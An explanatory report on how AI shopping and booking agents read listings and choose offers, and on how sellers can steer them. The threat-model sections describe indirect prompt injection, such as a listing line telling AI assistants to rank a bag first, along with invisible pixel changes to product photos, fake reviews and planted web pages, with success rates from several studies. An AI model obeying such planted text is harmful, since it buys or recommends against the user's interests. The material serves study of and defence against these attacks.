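# How sellers can steer AI shopping and booking agents through the listings they publish

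## What shopping and booking agents read before they buy

A shopping agent is an AI system that compares products for a user and then recommends or buys one. A booking agent does the same for hotels, rentals and flights. Both usually run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. Many current models also accept pictures. These agents rely on descriptions, a large share of them written by sellers, because they can't inspect a product or hotel room in person.

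Sellers describe each offer mainly through a listing, which combines free text, photographs and structured fields such as price and dimensions. They have always written listings to persuade people, and for more than two decades they have also written them to rank well in search engines. When a buyer uses an agent, the agent reads the listing first, and the buyer may never open it. A seller who learns what affects the agent's choices can therefore influence a purchase without breaking into any system.

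### From request to purchase

When a user asks for "a carry-on backpack under $150 that fits a 16-inch laptop", the agent first turns the request into requirements. The price limit and laptop size are easy to check, but "carry-on" is harder because airlines set different size limits and the user has not named an airline. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a shopping mode that asks clarifying questions at this point and draws on the user's past conversations.

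So far, everything the agent has read comes from the user or the company that runs the agent, but the model also draws on what it learned in training. *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, an OpenAI help page, lists several factors that determine which products appear, including what the model generates before it considers any search results. A brand that appeared often in the training data may therefore be more likely to show up than a new one.

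Agents still make mistakes fairly often. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports a trial in which Visa told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misinterpreted the shopper's preferences or failed to ask the right questions.

Next the agent looks for backpacks. If it works inside one marketplace, it uses that marketplace's search engine, and the marketplace's ranking determines which bags it sees. If it works across the web, it can combine ordinary web search with product feeds. A feed is a data file or connection through which a merchant supplies its catalogue in a fixed format, with labelled fields for title, price and so on. OpenAI takes feeds through the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a technical standard it developed with the payments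 company Stripe. According to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), Target, Sephora and Best Buy already use ACP for this, and merchants on Shopify appear through Shopify's own catalogue without extra work.

The agent's search produces a candidate set, the handful of offers it will compare. A bag that would fit the laptop can miss this set only because its seller never stated the compartment's size.

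The agent then gathers details on each candidate. *SafeGEO* (2026), a study of recommendation agents, used ChatGPT's shopping research to collect source material. It instructed the tool to open whatever a careful buyer would consult, including official product and specification pages, independent buyer guides, professional reviews, community discussions and retailer listings. These texts have different authors and reach the model in different forms.

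| What the agent reads | Who writes it | How it usually arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Request and saved preferences | The user | Text of the conversation |
| Title, description, specifications | The seller | Page text, product feed or screenshot |
| Photographs of the product or room | The seller | Image files, or part of a screenshot |
| Price, stock, shipping or refund terms | The seller, sometimes through a data supplier | Product feed or page text |
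| Star ratings and reviews | Buyers, through the platform or a review site | Page text, or a number in a field |
| Order of results, badges such as "Sponsored" | The platform | Screenshot or ranked list |
| Buying guides, forum threads | Outside websites | Page text |

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) compares two of these forms using a mock store that shows an agent eight listings in two rows of four. In the main version, the model receives a screenshot that includes the listings' titles, photographs, badges and positions on the page. In another version, it receives a ranked list in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields, with no pictures. An offer's position affected the agent's choice in both versions. Agents can also download a page and read its text, which may include passages that people never see on screen.

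Structured fields may be no more neutral than the seller's own text. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that fills gaps in product catalogues from the seller's text and pictures and from commercial data suppliers' records, and searches the web only when those leave an attribute unresolved. A field that gives the laptop size as 16 inches may therefore only repeat the seller's claim. The agent may then reword that claim, so that the user reads that the bag fits the laptop in the assistant's words. ChatGPT sometimes writes its own simplified titles and descriptions, adds labels such as "Budget-friendly" and summarises reviews from public websites. OpenAI does not verify those reviews or ratings.

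The agent then ranks the candidates. OpenAI gives no fixed formula. Price counts for more if the shopper states a budget, and otherwise the model may focus on other qualities. When several merchants sell the same bag, ChatGPT ranks the merchants by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the product or is its primary seller. Finally, the agent either recommends a bag, with a link to the retailer, or pays for it.

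Booking follows the same path, but the terms make up more of the offer. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready merchants are for agents, uses the example of a round trip for one adult with one carry-on bag, costing at most $200 in total and fully refundable if cancelled within 24 hours. The merchant decides whether to admit the agent to its site, how clearly to state the full price and refund conditions, and whether to leave a lasting record of those terms. The site that advertises an offer often hands the booking to a separate operator, so an agent may read one company's promises and accept another's terms.

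### Evidence and instructions

A language model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the seller's description, and the model computes each word of its reply from all of them together. The prompt template in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of when an agent should buy without asking, puts the user's history, the product's name and price, and the evidence about the product in a single message.

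A well-designed database receives commands through one channel and customers' text through another, so it can store a product name that looks like a command without running it. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train the model to give the operator and the user precedence over text from web pages. Both measures make the model less likely to obey instructions on a web page, but this resistance is learned and sometimes fails. The agent also cannot ignore what sellers write, because it has to use details such as a laptop's stated size to choose a product.

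Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. The term covers any text in material an AI reads that acts as an instruction the user never gave. The attacker only has to leave the text where the agent will find it, without ever talking to the agent. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) illustrates, but does not measure, how a command to buy hidden in a product description could trick a shopping agent into buying.

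Generative engine optimization (GEO) means rewriting content so that AI systems show, cite or recommend it more often. The name comes from a 2024 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) note in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* that retailers already alter their websites for this purpose. Much GEO is harmless or even useful, such as when the backpack's seller adds the dimensions of the laptop compartment. GEO influences the agent's comparison by supplying better evidence, or something that looks like it, whereas an injection tries to make the agent skip the comparison. In practice the two overlap. For example, a line declaring that every careful comparison ends with this bag reads like sales copy but may still work as an instruction.

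### Assistance and delegation

How much the seller's text matters also depends on who makes the choice. Guo and colleagues use the word assistance for a system that narrows the options and leaves the final choice to the person. Under delegation, as they define it, the agent selects the product and the person approves the purchase. One service can offer both. For the backpack, assistance might produce three bags with their prices and trade-offs, and delegation one bag with a button to confirm. The button is a weaker check than it looks, because a user who approves a $139 bag can see that the price is under the limit but cannot tell from the price that the agent passed over a better bag.

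An assistant that only recommends products leaves more of the decision to the shopper, but its shortlist still influences what they choose. Guo and colleagues show this in an economic model with no dishonest sellers. Three products have high, middle and low quality, and shoppers give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality. Without AI, a shopper compares the high- and low-quality products and buys the better one. With AI, the assistant correctly recommends the high- and middle-quality products. The best product now costs less than before, but its higher price stands out next to a close rival. Some shoppers therefore switch to the middle product and lose more in quality than they save. The result is theoretical and assumes the assistant knows each shopper's preferences exactly.

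There is also evidence from real shoppers, at least about which products they view. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants to their later browsing at twenty large retailers. Shoppers who had not visited the store in the past week viewed the named product's page within a day after 2.07% of answers, compared with 0.02% in the same people's earlier weeks. On days when these shoppers opened any product page at the store, they viewed a product from their own answer 44% of the time. When the researchers substituted another person's matched answer, the figure fell to 1.5%.

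These findings call for some caution because both authors work for Scrunch AI, a vendor in this field, they do not disclose the size of their panel, and they observed visits, not purchases. They did find the same pattern in a separate five-month period. Shoppers also kept browsing after they reached the store, so when an agent assists a shopper, its recommendation gets the seller a close look but not yet a sale.

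According to *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), how much a person should delegate to an agent depends on how exactly they can state a preference, how easily anyone can verify the outcome and how much is at stake. By that reasoning, a person could leave paper towels to an agent but not a honeymoon hotel. But in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Ndidi Oteh, chief executive of the marketing and design firm Accenture Song, expects travel to move to agents first, because booking sites have already trained people to take recommendations, and household staples to come next.

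### Products and use in late 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reported the launch of Instant Checkout, which let users buy from Etsy sellers inside the chat. In March 2026, OpenAI conceded that the first version lacked flexibility. It let merchants use their own checkouts and concentrated on helping people find products.

Payment returned in another form on 13 November 2026, with a wallet that lets OpenAI's agents pay without seeing the user's card details, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes. It is available first to Pro subscribers in the United States, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Dots can help book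 hotels in the same way, according to 金融界's *OpenAI联合美国运通、万事达和Visa推出ChatGPT钱包，初期仅限美国成年Pro用户* (2026). OpenAI expects to let users delegate purchases later, within limits on spending, category or time, Reuters reports in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

Google launched its Universal Cart in the United States on 15 October 2026. *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026) describes a cart that works across Search and the Gemini app, organises items from several retailers and tracks price drops. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cart also takes payment, and that Google plans to bring it to Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom next, but not to the EU. The cart runs on the Universal Commerce Protocol, according to *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search* (Schwartz, 2026). The protocol is Google's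 standard for connecting AI products, merchants and payment providers.

Amazon's Alexa for Shopping compares products, fills carts and handles routine purchases. Amazon counts more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Guo and colleagues note that Amazon's Shop Direct programme also includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants outside its own store, and that an agent can complete the purchase for tens of millions of them.

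Amazon is less open to other companies' agents. Meta's Muse can research products and buy them with the user's approval, but Amazon blocked the agent from its store in September 2026, according to Herrera's *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (2026). Other retailers set different limits on agents, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports. Which agents read a listing therefore depends partly on where the seller publishes it.

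AI agents still complete few purchases. Oteh put their share at under 1% of US purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, and Lichtenberg compares her figure with two others. The payments company Adyen found that agents accounted for less than 0.5% of the payments it processed. Accertify, a fraud-prevention firm, found agent orders at 55% of the online retailers in its sample, but they made up well under 1% of purchases. Adyen and Accertify use different data, so the order of magnitude seems fairly reliable. Oteh expects the share to be closer to 10% around Cyber Monday next year.

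Many more people use AI to help them shop than to buy for them. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, many of whom research products with it. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions. In an Accenture survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping.

Growth figures for AI traffic can mislead because the traffic started from such a small base. Emarketer counts a 393% rise in AI-referred visits to US retail sites in a year, yet a Bain & Company analysis puts AI assistants at under 1% of retailers' web traffic. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days. That figure has the same problem, and it comes from Cheq, a security company whose business is verifying AI shopping agents.

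Referral counts can also be too low. Iannelli and Ai found that 81% of the extra store visits after a recommendation carried no sign of the assistant's link. Many shoppers typed the product's name into a search engine, so the store recorded their visits as ordinary search visits.

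## An attacker who can only publish a listing

The attacker in this threat is an ordinary seller with an ordinary account. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, define what such a seller can do when an agent chooses among competing entries in a catalogue:

- It reads the public catalogue, including its rivals' entries, as any visitor can.
- It writes free text in its own entry and nowhere else, through the normal publishing form and under its own name.
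- It never contacts the agent or the user, deals with the platform only to publish, and has no control over timing.
- Its account is genuine, and its entry passes every integrity check the platform runs.

An auditor looking for forged accounts or tampered pages would therefore find nothing wrong. The seller cannot change rivals' entries, the order in which the agent retrieves offers, the model, the prompt or the user's request. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets similar limits for online shops. Its attacker also cannot rewrite the page's structure, open pop-up windows, see the agent's hidden state, or touch the payment and login systems. The paper assumes that the platform is neutral and does not collude with anyone.

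Louck and colleagues mostly tested software packages, and their attacker cannot alter structured fields, even in its own entry. A shop seller has somewhat more control, because it usually sets the price, fills in the dimensions and uploads the photographs. The seller gains little by lying about the price, which the buyer sees at checkout, but the buyer may not notice a false claim about what size of laptop a bag holds until the bag arrives.

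The seller never sees the buyer's session, but it can also test different descriptions beforehand through its own account with a public shopping agent. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* that an attacker can simulate an agent's responses almost exactly and improve the listing's text quickly.

According to Louck and colleagues, even well-rehearsed text has an effect only if it reaches the material the agent reasons over and bears on the criterion the agent is using. A claim about stain resistance will not help a backpack if the agent is comparing laptop compartments.

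### Adding reviews or web pages

Some attacks need more than a listing. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who posts reviews on public sites. The attacker only needs to be able to post and to know their offer's category, because they can use one set of reviews for every request in that category.

Faking reviews takes more work on pages that already have many genuine ones. Zendel and colleagues made a quarter of the reviews on each test page fake. To reach that share, a seller would have to add four reviews to a page with 12 genuine ones, but 100 to a page with 300. Faking reviews also risks exposure, because the seller has to pose as its own customers and no longer passes as a genuine account holder. Review platforms look for accounts that act together or post about the same businesses within a short period, and these signals can reveal a fake review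 even if it reads like a real one.

A seller who publishes web pages has more room to write but less certainty that an agent will read them. In the attack Davidson and colleagues tested, the listing mentions an invented term and outside pages tell a false story about it. The agent must have a search tool, decide to look up the term and retrieve one of the planted pages. The seller has to pay for sites that look legitimate and cannot set their search ranking, although few or no other pages compete for an invented term. Davidson and colleagues supplied the search result themselves, so their test does not show how often a real search engine would return such a page.

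### Why many published success rates are too high for a seller

Published tests often give the attacker powers that no seller has. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inserts text into search results as well as product descriptions over many turns, and revises the text as the agent responds. Its framework also covers attackers who can read the agent's internal reasoning. A seller writes its listing before the session begins and gets no report of what the agent did with it.

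*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) starts with a merchant who alters only its own product photograph, using pixel changes too small for people to notice. To calculate those changes, the merchant also needs the screenshot the agent will see, or a page layout stable enough to predict it. Qian and Kang say that this goes beyond an ordinary upload. When they had full access to the agent's model, the altered photograph made it choose the expensive item over the cheaper one in about 80% of scenarios. The rate was 35% to 41% against three commercial models that they could not inspect. Those lower rates still assume a known layout and a single choice between two items.

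Wang and colleagues measured how much extra access helps an attacker. Attacks written into the user's own request succeeded in 77% to 92% of runs, depending on the agent, compared with 42% to 69% for attacks planted in shop content. The researchers included the user-request attacks only as a reference point.

A test can also overstate the threat by skipping the steps before the choice. A listing's text has no effect unless the agent finds the listing, shortlists it and reads the relevant passage. Suppose an agent shortlists a backpack in 30% of relevant searches and picks it 60% of the time after reading its listing. The seller then wins 18% of those searches, but a test that starts with the shortlist would give a figure of 60%. *SafeGEO* is such a test, because it includes the seller's rewritten page among the sources in every trial. When Zendel and colleagues added a search step, their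 attack's success rate ranged from 1% to 57%, depending on the search method and the number of pages retrieved.

Part of this gap may close as agents improve. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, an attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs when the agent started at the planted text and in 70.8% when it had to complete the whole task. The difference seems to come from agents that failed before they reached the text. A more competent agent would reach it more often, so its users would be more exposed to the attack.

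### Steering by the platform or the operator

A seller can also pay for influence, through sponsored placement or a higher commission. The platform or the agent's operator then does the steering and, unlike the seller, can rank the results, write the agent's instructions and word the recommendation.

Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which a fifth of the e-books were sponsored. Participants chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time through an AI assistant and 22.4% of the time through ordinary search, and most did not notice the steering. Liu's own study is about travel sites that earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines. Liu showed a simulated traveller the same package twice, once with a message from an agent that knew about the commissions and once with a plain factual description. Two models played the traveller, and one of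 them accepted the package more often with the agent's message, by 7.69 percentage points over 143 pairs. Liu chose packages that the traveller was close to accepting or refusing, so we can't infer much about ordinary bookings from this figure.

The companies that run an agent's external tools can also insert ads. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of 101,363 open servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The operator had inserted the ads on about half of the 226 servers that returned them. Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored. Many were affiliate links, which can earn the operator a commission without changing which products the agent sees.

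The two threats call for different remedies because a platform can remove a deceptive seller's listing but has little reason to stop steering that it is paid to do. The same seller may use both routes, for example by buying a "Sponsored" badge for a listing that makes a false claim. A test of the listing's effect therefore has to vary the seller's content while keeping the badge, the position and the agent's instructions the same.

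### Four versions of one listing

Persuasion is hard to separate from manipulation. Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a carry-on backpack under $150 that fits a 16-inch laptop. One seller's bag costs $139 and meets the airline's size limit, but it only holds laptops up to 15 inches.

In the first version of its listing, the seller adds clear, true facts about the bag's outer dimensions, weight and 15-inch laptop limit. The agent can now rule the bag out for this user and recommend it to someone with a smaller laptop, so the seller loses this sale but may gain another.

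The second version is also true, but flattering. It mentions 40,000 bags sold and an award for the zips, repeats "carry-on backpack" in a question-and-answer layout, and leaves out the laptop limit. *SafeGEO* sorts manipulative rewriting into seven tactics, and this version uses three of them: adding a lot of praise that has little to do with the request, omitting a drawback, and formatting the text so that the product stands out to a model.

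In the third version, the seller falsely states that a 16-inch laptop fits, which is another of the seven moves. The seller could support the claim by presenting its own page as an independent buying guide or by adding vague references to experts and benchmarks, which are also among the seven.

The fourth version adds a line telling AI assistants to rank this bag first. This is the seventh move, an instruction to the model, and the seller can use it even when every fact in the listing is true.

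A rule against false statements would therefore catch the third version but could miss the fourth. Davidson and colleagues instead separate claims that a reader can assess and reject from content that bypasses the reader's judgement and exploits how the reader processes information. By that standard the instruction is manipulation, while an agent could at least check the false claim about the laptop. The flattering version contains both kinds of content, since the award is a claim but the repeated phrases are meant to catch the model's attention. Davidson and colleagues accept that the boundary is not always clear, and that text tuned to how an agent weighs legitimate evidence is hard to classify.

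They also propose a platform rule called instruction integrity, which forbids listings built to steer the AI system that reads them. The rule would clearly forbid the fourth version and might forbid the layout of the second. Louck and colleagues ask instead whether a seller is entitled to speak about the subject of its claim. That test is useful when a seller says that a rival's product has been discontinued, but all four versions here would pass it because they describe the seller's own bag.

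### A formal test for harmful promotion

*SafeGEO* judges a rewrite by its result. It compares the agent's ranking before and after the seller's text changes, while the real products stay the same. For a single request, it uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The product the seller wants to promote |
| i* | The best candidate for this user, according to the reference ranking |
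| π and π′ | The agent's ranking with the control text and with the rewritten text |
| r(t; π) | The position of t in ranking π, where 1 is the top |
| Δr | The number of places gained: r(t; π) − r(t; π′) |
| φ(t) | 1 if t meets every hard requirement, otherwise 0 |
| U(t) | A score for how well t suits the user |

The rewrite causes harmful promotion when it moves the product up (Δr > 0) even though another candidate suits the user better (U(t) < U(i*)) or the product fails a stated requirement (φ(t) = 0).

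The score U has three parts:

U(i) = α κ(i) + (1 − α) Σ wⱼ gⱼ(i) − λ R(i)

κ(i) is the share of hard requirements that product i meets. Each gⱼ(i) is the product's score from 0 to 1 on one of the user's softer preferences, such as comfort, and wⱼ is that preference's weight. R(i) is the sum of penalties for problems such as missing evidence, safety concerns or a severe mismatch. The constants α and λ set how much the requirements and the penalties count.

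The backpack meets two of the three hard requirements, price and carry-on size, so κ = 2/3 and φ = 0. The reference ranking puts every product with φ = 1 above it, no matter how comfortable the backpack is. If the false laptop claim lifts it from sixth to second, Δr = 4 and the promotion is harmful.

The test does not measure whether a listing is honest. The flattering version would count as harmful if it produced the same rise. An instruction to the agent would not count as harmful if the bag were the best candidate, even though the agent would have followed a stranger's instruction.

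Whether a listing change counts as harmful also depends on the control text. Suppose a different bag is the second-best candidate but ranks fifth because its listing is vague. If the seller adds true measurements and the bag rises to second, the change counts as harmful under the formula alone, because a better candidate exists. *SafeGEO* addresses this partly by defining an attack as requiring an intention to promote an inferior product, and partly by adding a second control. This control is a truthful rewrite that uses the attack's ten-line format but still states the drawback. Comparing the attack with this rewrite removes the gain that comes from clear writing.

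The test does not measure the size of the harm either, since it counts a move from ninth place to eighth as well as a move to first. It also depends on a judgment about what the user requires. In *SafeGEO*, GPT-5.5 turned each request into hard requirements and weighted preferences, which the tested agents never saw. People audited 60 of the 600 cases. A shopper who would accept a smaller compartment for $50 less might disagree with the label.

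### Measuring success and loss

Selection share is the fraction of trials in which the agent picks a given offer. If an agent chose at random among eight offers, each would have a share of 12.5%. The effect of a rewrite is the change in selection share from a matched control, in percentage points.

Top-k rate is the fraction of trials in which an offer ranks among the first k, and it suits agents that give the user a shortlist. Davidson and colleagues use the top two of seven, and also report how many offers enter and leave that group. Suppose they test 70 offers, of which 20 start in the top two. If a rewrite brings in 15 of the other 50, the entry rate is 30%, and if 4 of the original 20 drop out, the exit rate is 20%. The top-two rate rises from 28.6% to 44.3%. *SafeGEO* uses the top three, and separately counts how often the first-ranked product breaks a hard requirement. Its three main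 models made that mistake in 23% to 39% of cases with no attack, so sellers cannot be blamed for all the errors measured under attack.

Attack success rate is the fraction of trials in which the attack succeeds, but researchers define success differently. Zendel and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent's answer names the attacker's offer as the main or only recommendation. Wang and colleagues require the agent to carry out an action, such as placing an order. An agent's recommendation can differ from its action. In 26.4% of cases in one test by Louck and colleagues, whether the attack counted as successful depended on whether it was judged by the package the agent named or the one it asked a tool to install. Wang and colleagues also record whether the attack disrupted the user's own task. An attack that leaves the task intact is harder to notice because the user still receives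 the kind of product they asked for.

These rates don't measure how much the user loses. A starting point for measuring that is the traveller's surplus in Liu's model, which is the value of a trip to the traveller minus its price. Suppose a couple value one hotel at $900 and can book it for $700, for a surplus of $200. A misleading listing leads their agent to book a hotel that they value at $850 and that costs $800, for a surplus of $50. They lose $150, of which $100 is the higher price and $50 is the lower value of the hotel to them. The loss should be measured against the hotel the agent would have booked without the misleading text, since an agent that already chooses badly causes some loss by itself. A researcher sets these values in a simulation, but real travellers seldom put a dollar figure on a hotel they have not seen.

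## How agents choose among products and hotels

To measure the effect of a misleading listing, researchers have to know how the agent chooses among ordinary ones. Agents will explain their choices when asked, but their explanations only partly match their behaviour. Researchers therefore vary the offers at random, record what the agent picks and infer its preferences from those choices.

### Inferring preferences from choices

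Allouah and colleagues tested how agents choose among products with ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), a mock store that shows eight listings in two rows of four. They took real Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines, and generated 500 random versions of the page for each category. Each version shuffled the products' positions, changed their prices, star ratings and review counts, and added tags such as "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only 3 Remaining" to some of them. The researchers asked the agent to buy something that would suit a typical person and gave no other requirements. Because the positions were random, product quality can't explain any preference the agent shows for the top row.

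The researchers then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for studying choices. It gives each product a score, called its utility, and converts the scores into probabilities. For product j on page version i, the utility is:

Uᵢⱼ = β₁·xᵢⱼ + β₂·tᵢⱼ + β₃·ln(priceᵢⱼ) + β₄·ratingᵢⱼ + β₅·ln(reviewsᵢⱼ) + θⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- xᵢⱼ is the product's position, and β₁ holds one number for the top row and one for each of the first three columns. The bottom row and the fourth column count as zero.
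- tᵢⱼ shows which tags the product carries, and β₂ holds one number for each tag.
- β₃, β₄ and β₅ are the weights on price, star rating and number of reviews. The logarithm (ln) means that a 10% price rise has the same effect on a $10 product as on a $500 one.
- θⱼ is the product's own appeal, such as its brand or design, which stays the same on every page.
- εᵢⱼ is a random term for whatever else affects a single choice.

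If V is the utility without the random term, the probability that the agent picks product j is:

Pᵢ(j) = exp(Vᵢⱼ) / [exp(Vᵢ₁) + exp(Vᵢ₂) + … + exp(Vᵢ₈)]

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the eight probabilities add up to 1. A computer then searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 sees eight identical products. Everything except position cancels out. The model's weight for the top row is 1.224, and its weights for the first three columns are −0.297, 0.557 and 0.416. The second slot in the top row scores 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781, and exp(1.781) is 5.94. The first slot in the bottom row scores −0.297, and exp(−0.297) is 0.74. The exponentials for all eight slots add up to 22.02. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore picks the first of these products 27% of the time and the second 3% of the time. The same calculation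 for all three models gives these selection shares, against 12.5% for a random choice:

| Slot | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, 1st | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, 2nd | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, 3rd | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, 4th | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, 1st | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, 2nd | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, 3rd | 7% | 4% | 14% |
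| Bottom row, 4th | 5% | 4% | 12% |

The weights also give a cue's price-equivalent, which is the price premium that cancels out the cue's effect, so that the agent picks a product with the cue over an otherwise matched one half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4, the price weight is −1.623 and the weight for the top row, relative to the bottom row, is 1.224. A product in the top row could cost exp(1.224 / 1.623) = 2.13 times as much as an otherwise identical one in the bottom row, or 113% more, and be chosen equally often.

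The formula assumes that the ratio between two products' probabilities depends only on their own scores, so it predicts that a new product will take the same proportion of sales from every rival, even if it closely resembles just one of them. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) also lists the mixed logit, a variant that relaxes this assumption by letting the weights vary.

### Price, ratings and reviews

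All three models in ACES preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, as a sensible shopper would, but they weighted these factors differently. The next table starts with a product that the agent picks 10% of the time and uses the published weights to estimate how often the agent would pick it after each individual change.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
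|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Moves from bottom row to top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gains "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

An extra tenth of a star helped a product more than a 10% discount, but agents don't always choose a product with a small advantage. In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues offered products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. When one product was 1% cheaper than the rest, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in 9.3% of trials. In some explanations, the agents dismissed the better offer as a display error or favoured the "standard"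 price.

Hotels show a similar pattern. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) asked twelve models to recommend one hotel from each set of five invented ones. A short text card described each as a 4-star hotel near the city centre. The cards varied randomly in seven attributes: guest rating, number of reviews, age of the latest review, price, chain membership, an environmental certificate, and a line saying that management responds to reviews. Each model received 3,024 sets, with requests from a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability.

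The main measure is the average change in a hotel's chance of being recommended when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. Raising the guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 added 31.6 percentage points (pp), while raising the price from $129 to $249 subtracted 30.0 pp. The environmental certificate added 11.6 pp, and having 2,100 reviews instead of 45 added 8.3 pp. A recent review added only 1.6 pp. The line about management responses had almost no effect (0.1 pp), although hotels often get advice to respond to reviews. A high rating also had a larger effect when the hotel had many reviews.

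Baig and colleagues converted these effects to dollars by dividing them by the effect of price per dollar. A $120 increase lowered a hotel's chance of being chosen by 30.0 pp, or 0.25 pp per dollar, so the higher rating was worth about $126 a night and the certificate about $46. These values use the average effect per dollar. The first $60 of the increase lowered the chance by 21.4 pp and the second $60 by only 8.7 pp, so the same certificate would justify a smaller premium for a cheap hotel than for an expensive one.

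The size of an effect also depends on what the user has said. The certificate was worth $65 a night for the environmentally minded couple and $37 for the family. In ACES, instructing GPT-4.1 to ignore position and telling it that the user was price-sensitive made its price weight almost six times as large and removed nearly all the influence of the "Overall Pick" tag. When a user states a clear priority, every other cue therefore has less influence, including those a seller might add to mislead the agent.

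### The same hotels at different prices

Agents that all like low prices and high ratings can still buy very different things. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, tested 28 models on 3,600 choices among 179 real New York hotels, half of them between two hotels and half among three. For the pairs, Kireyev used a two-option version of the logit:

Pr(A) = σ(c + f(p_A) − f(p_B) + (x_A − x_B)·γ)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability, f(p) is the effect of the price, x lists the hotel's other attributes, and γ lists their weights. The constant c is the effect of being listed first. Kireyev showed each pair in both orders, which separates that effect from the appeal of the hotels.

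In one pair of hotels, the 3-star costs $148 with a guest score of 8.0 out of 10, and the 4-star costs $281 with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper hotel, while Gemma3 4B and Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one. Either choice could suit some travelers. Across all the pairs, GPT-5.4 booked at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even among the models that chose most consistently, averages ranged from $247 to $346.

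Kireyev also calculated what each model would pay for one extra point of guest score on a room costing about $250. GPT-5.4 would pay $107, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano would pay $222 and $500. Across all the models, the amount ranged from $68 to $1,071. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict whether they gave more weight to price or quality.

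Published studies of human bookings put the value of an extra point in a hotel's guest score between zero and about $61, so the agents seem to overvalue guest scores. The comparison is rough because those studies measured different things and nobody has given people the PriceBench choices. The dollar figures also depend on the prompt, and Phi-4 Mini's fell from $1,020 to $147 when it had to reason in writing before answering. The ranking of the models changed much less than the amounts, so a seller could use it to tell which agents are likely to pay for quality, but not how much they would pay.

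Models also differ in how they respond to rising prices. GPT-5.4 became less likely to book fairly steadily as the price rose, whereas Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B barely reacted until about $200 and then became much less likely to book. A hotel selling to either of these two models could raise its price from $150 to $190 and lose few bookings. GPT-5.4 Nano slightly preferred rooms priced just above the cheapest tenth to the very cheapest, as if a very low price suggested poor quality.

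### Position on the page

In ACES, position still affected choices when the agents read a ranked list of plain data without pictures. Claude Sonnet 4 was seven times as likely to pick a product when it was listed first as when it was listed last. Telling the agents not to let position influence them made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 on the page with pictures. It weakened the effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash but did not remove it.

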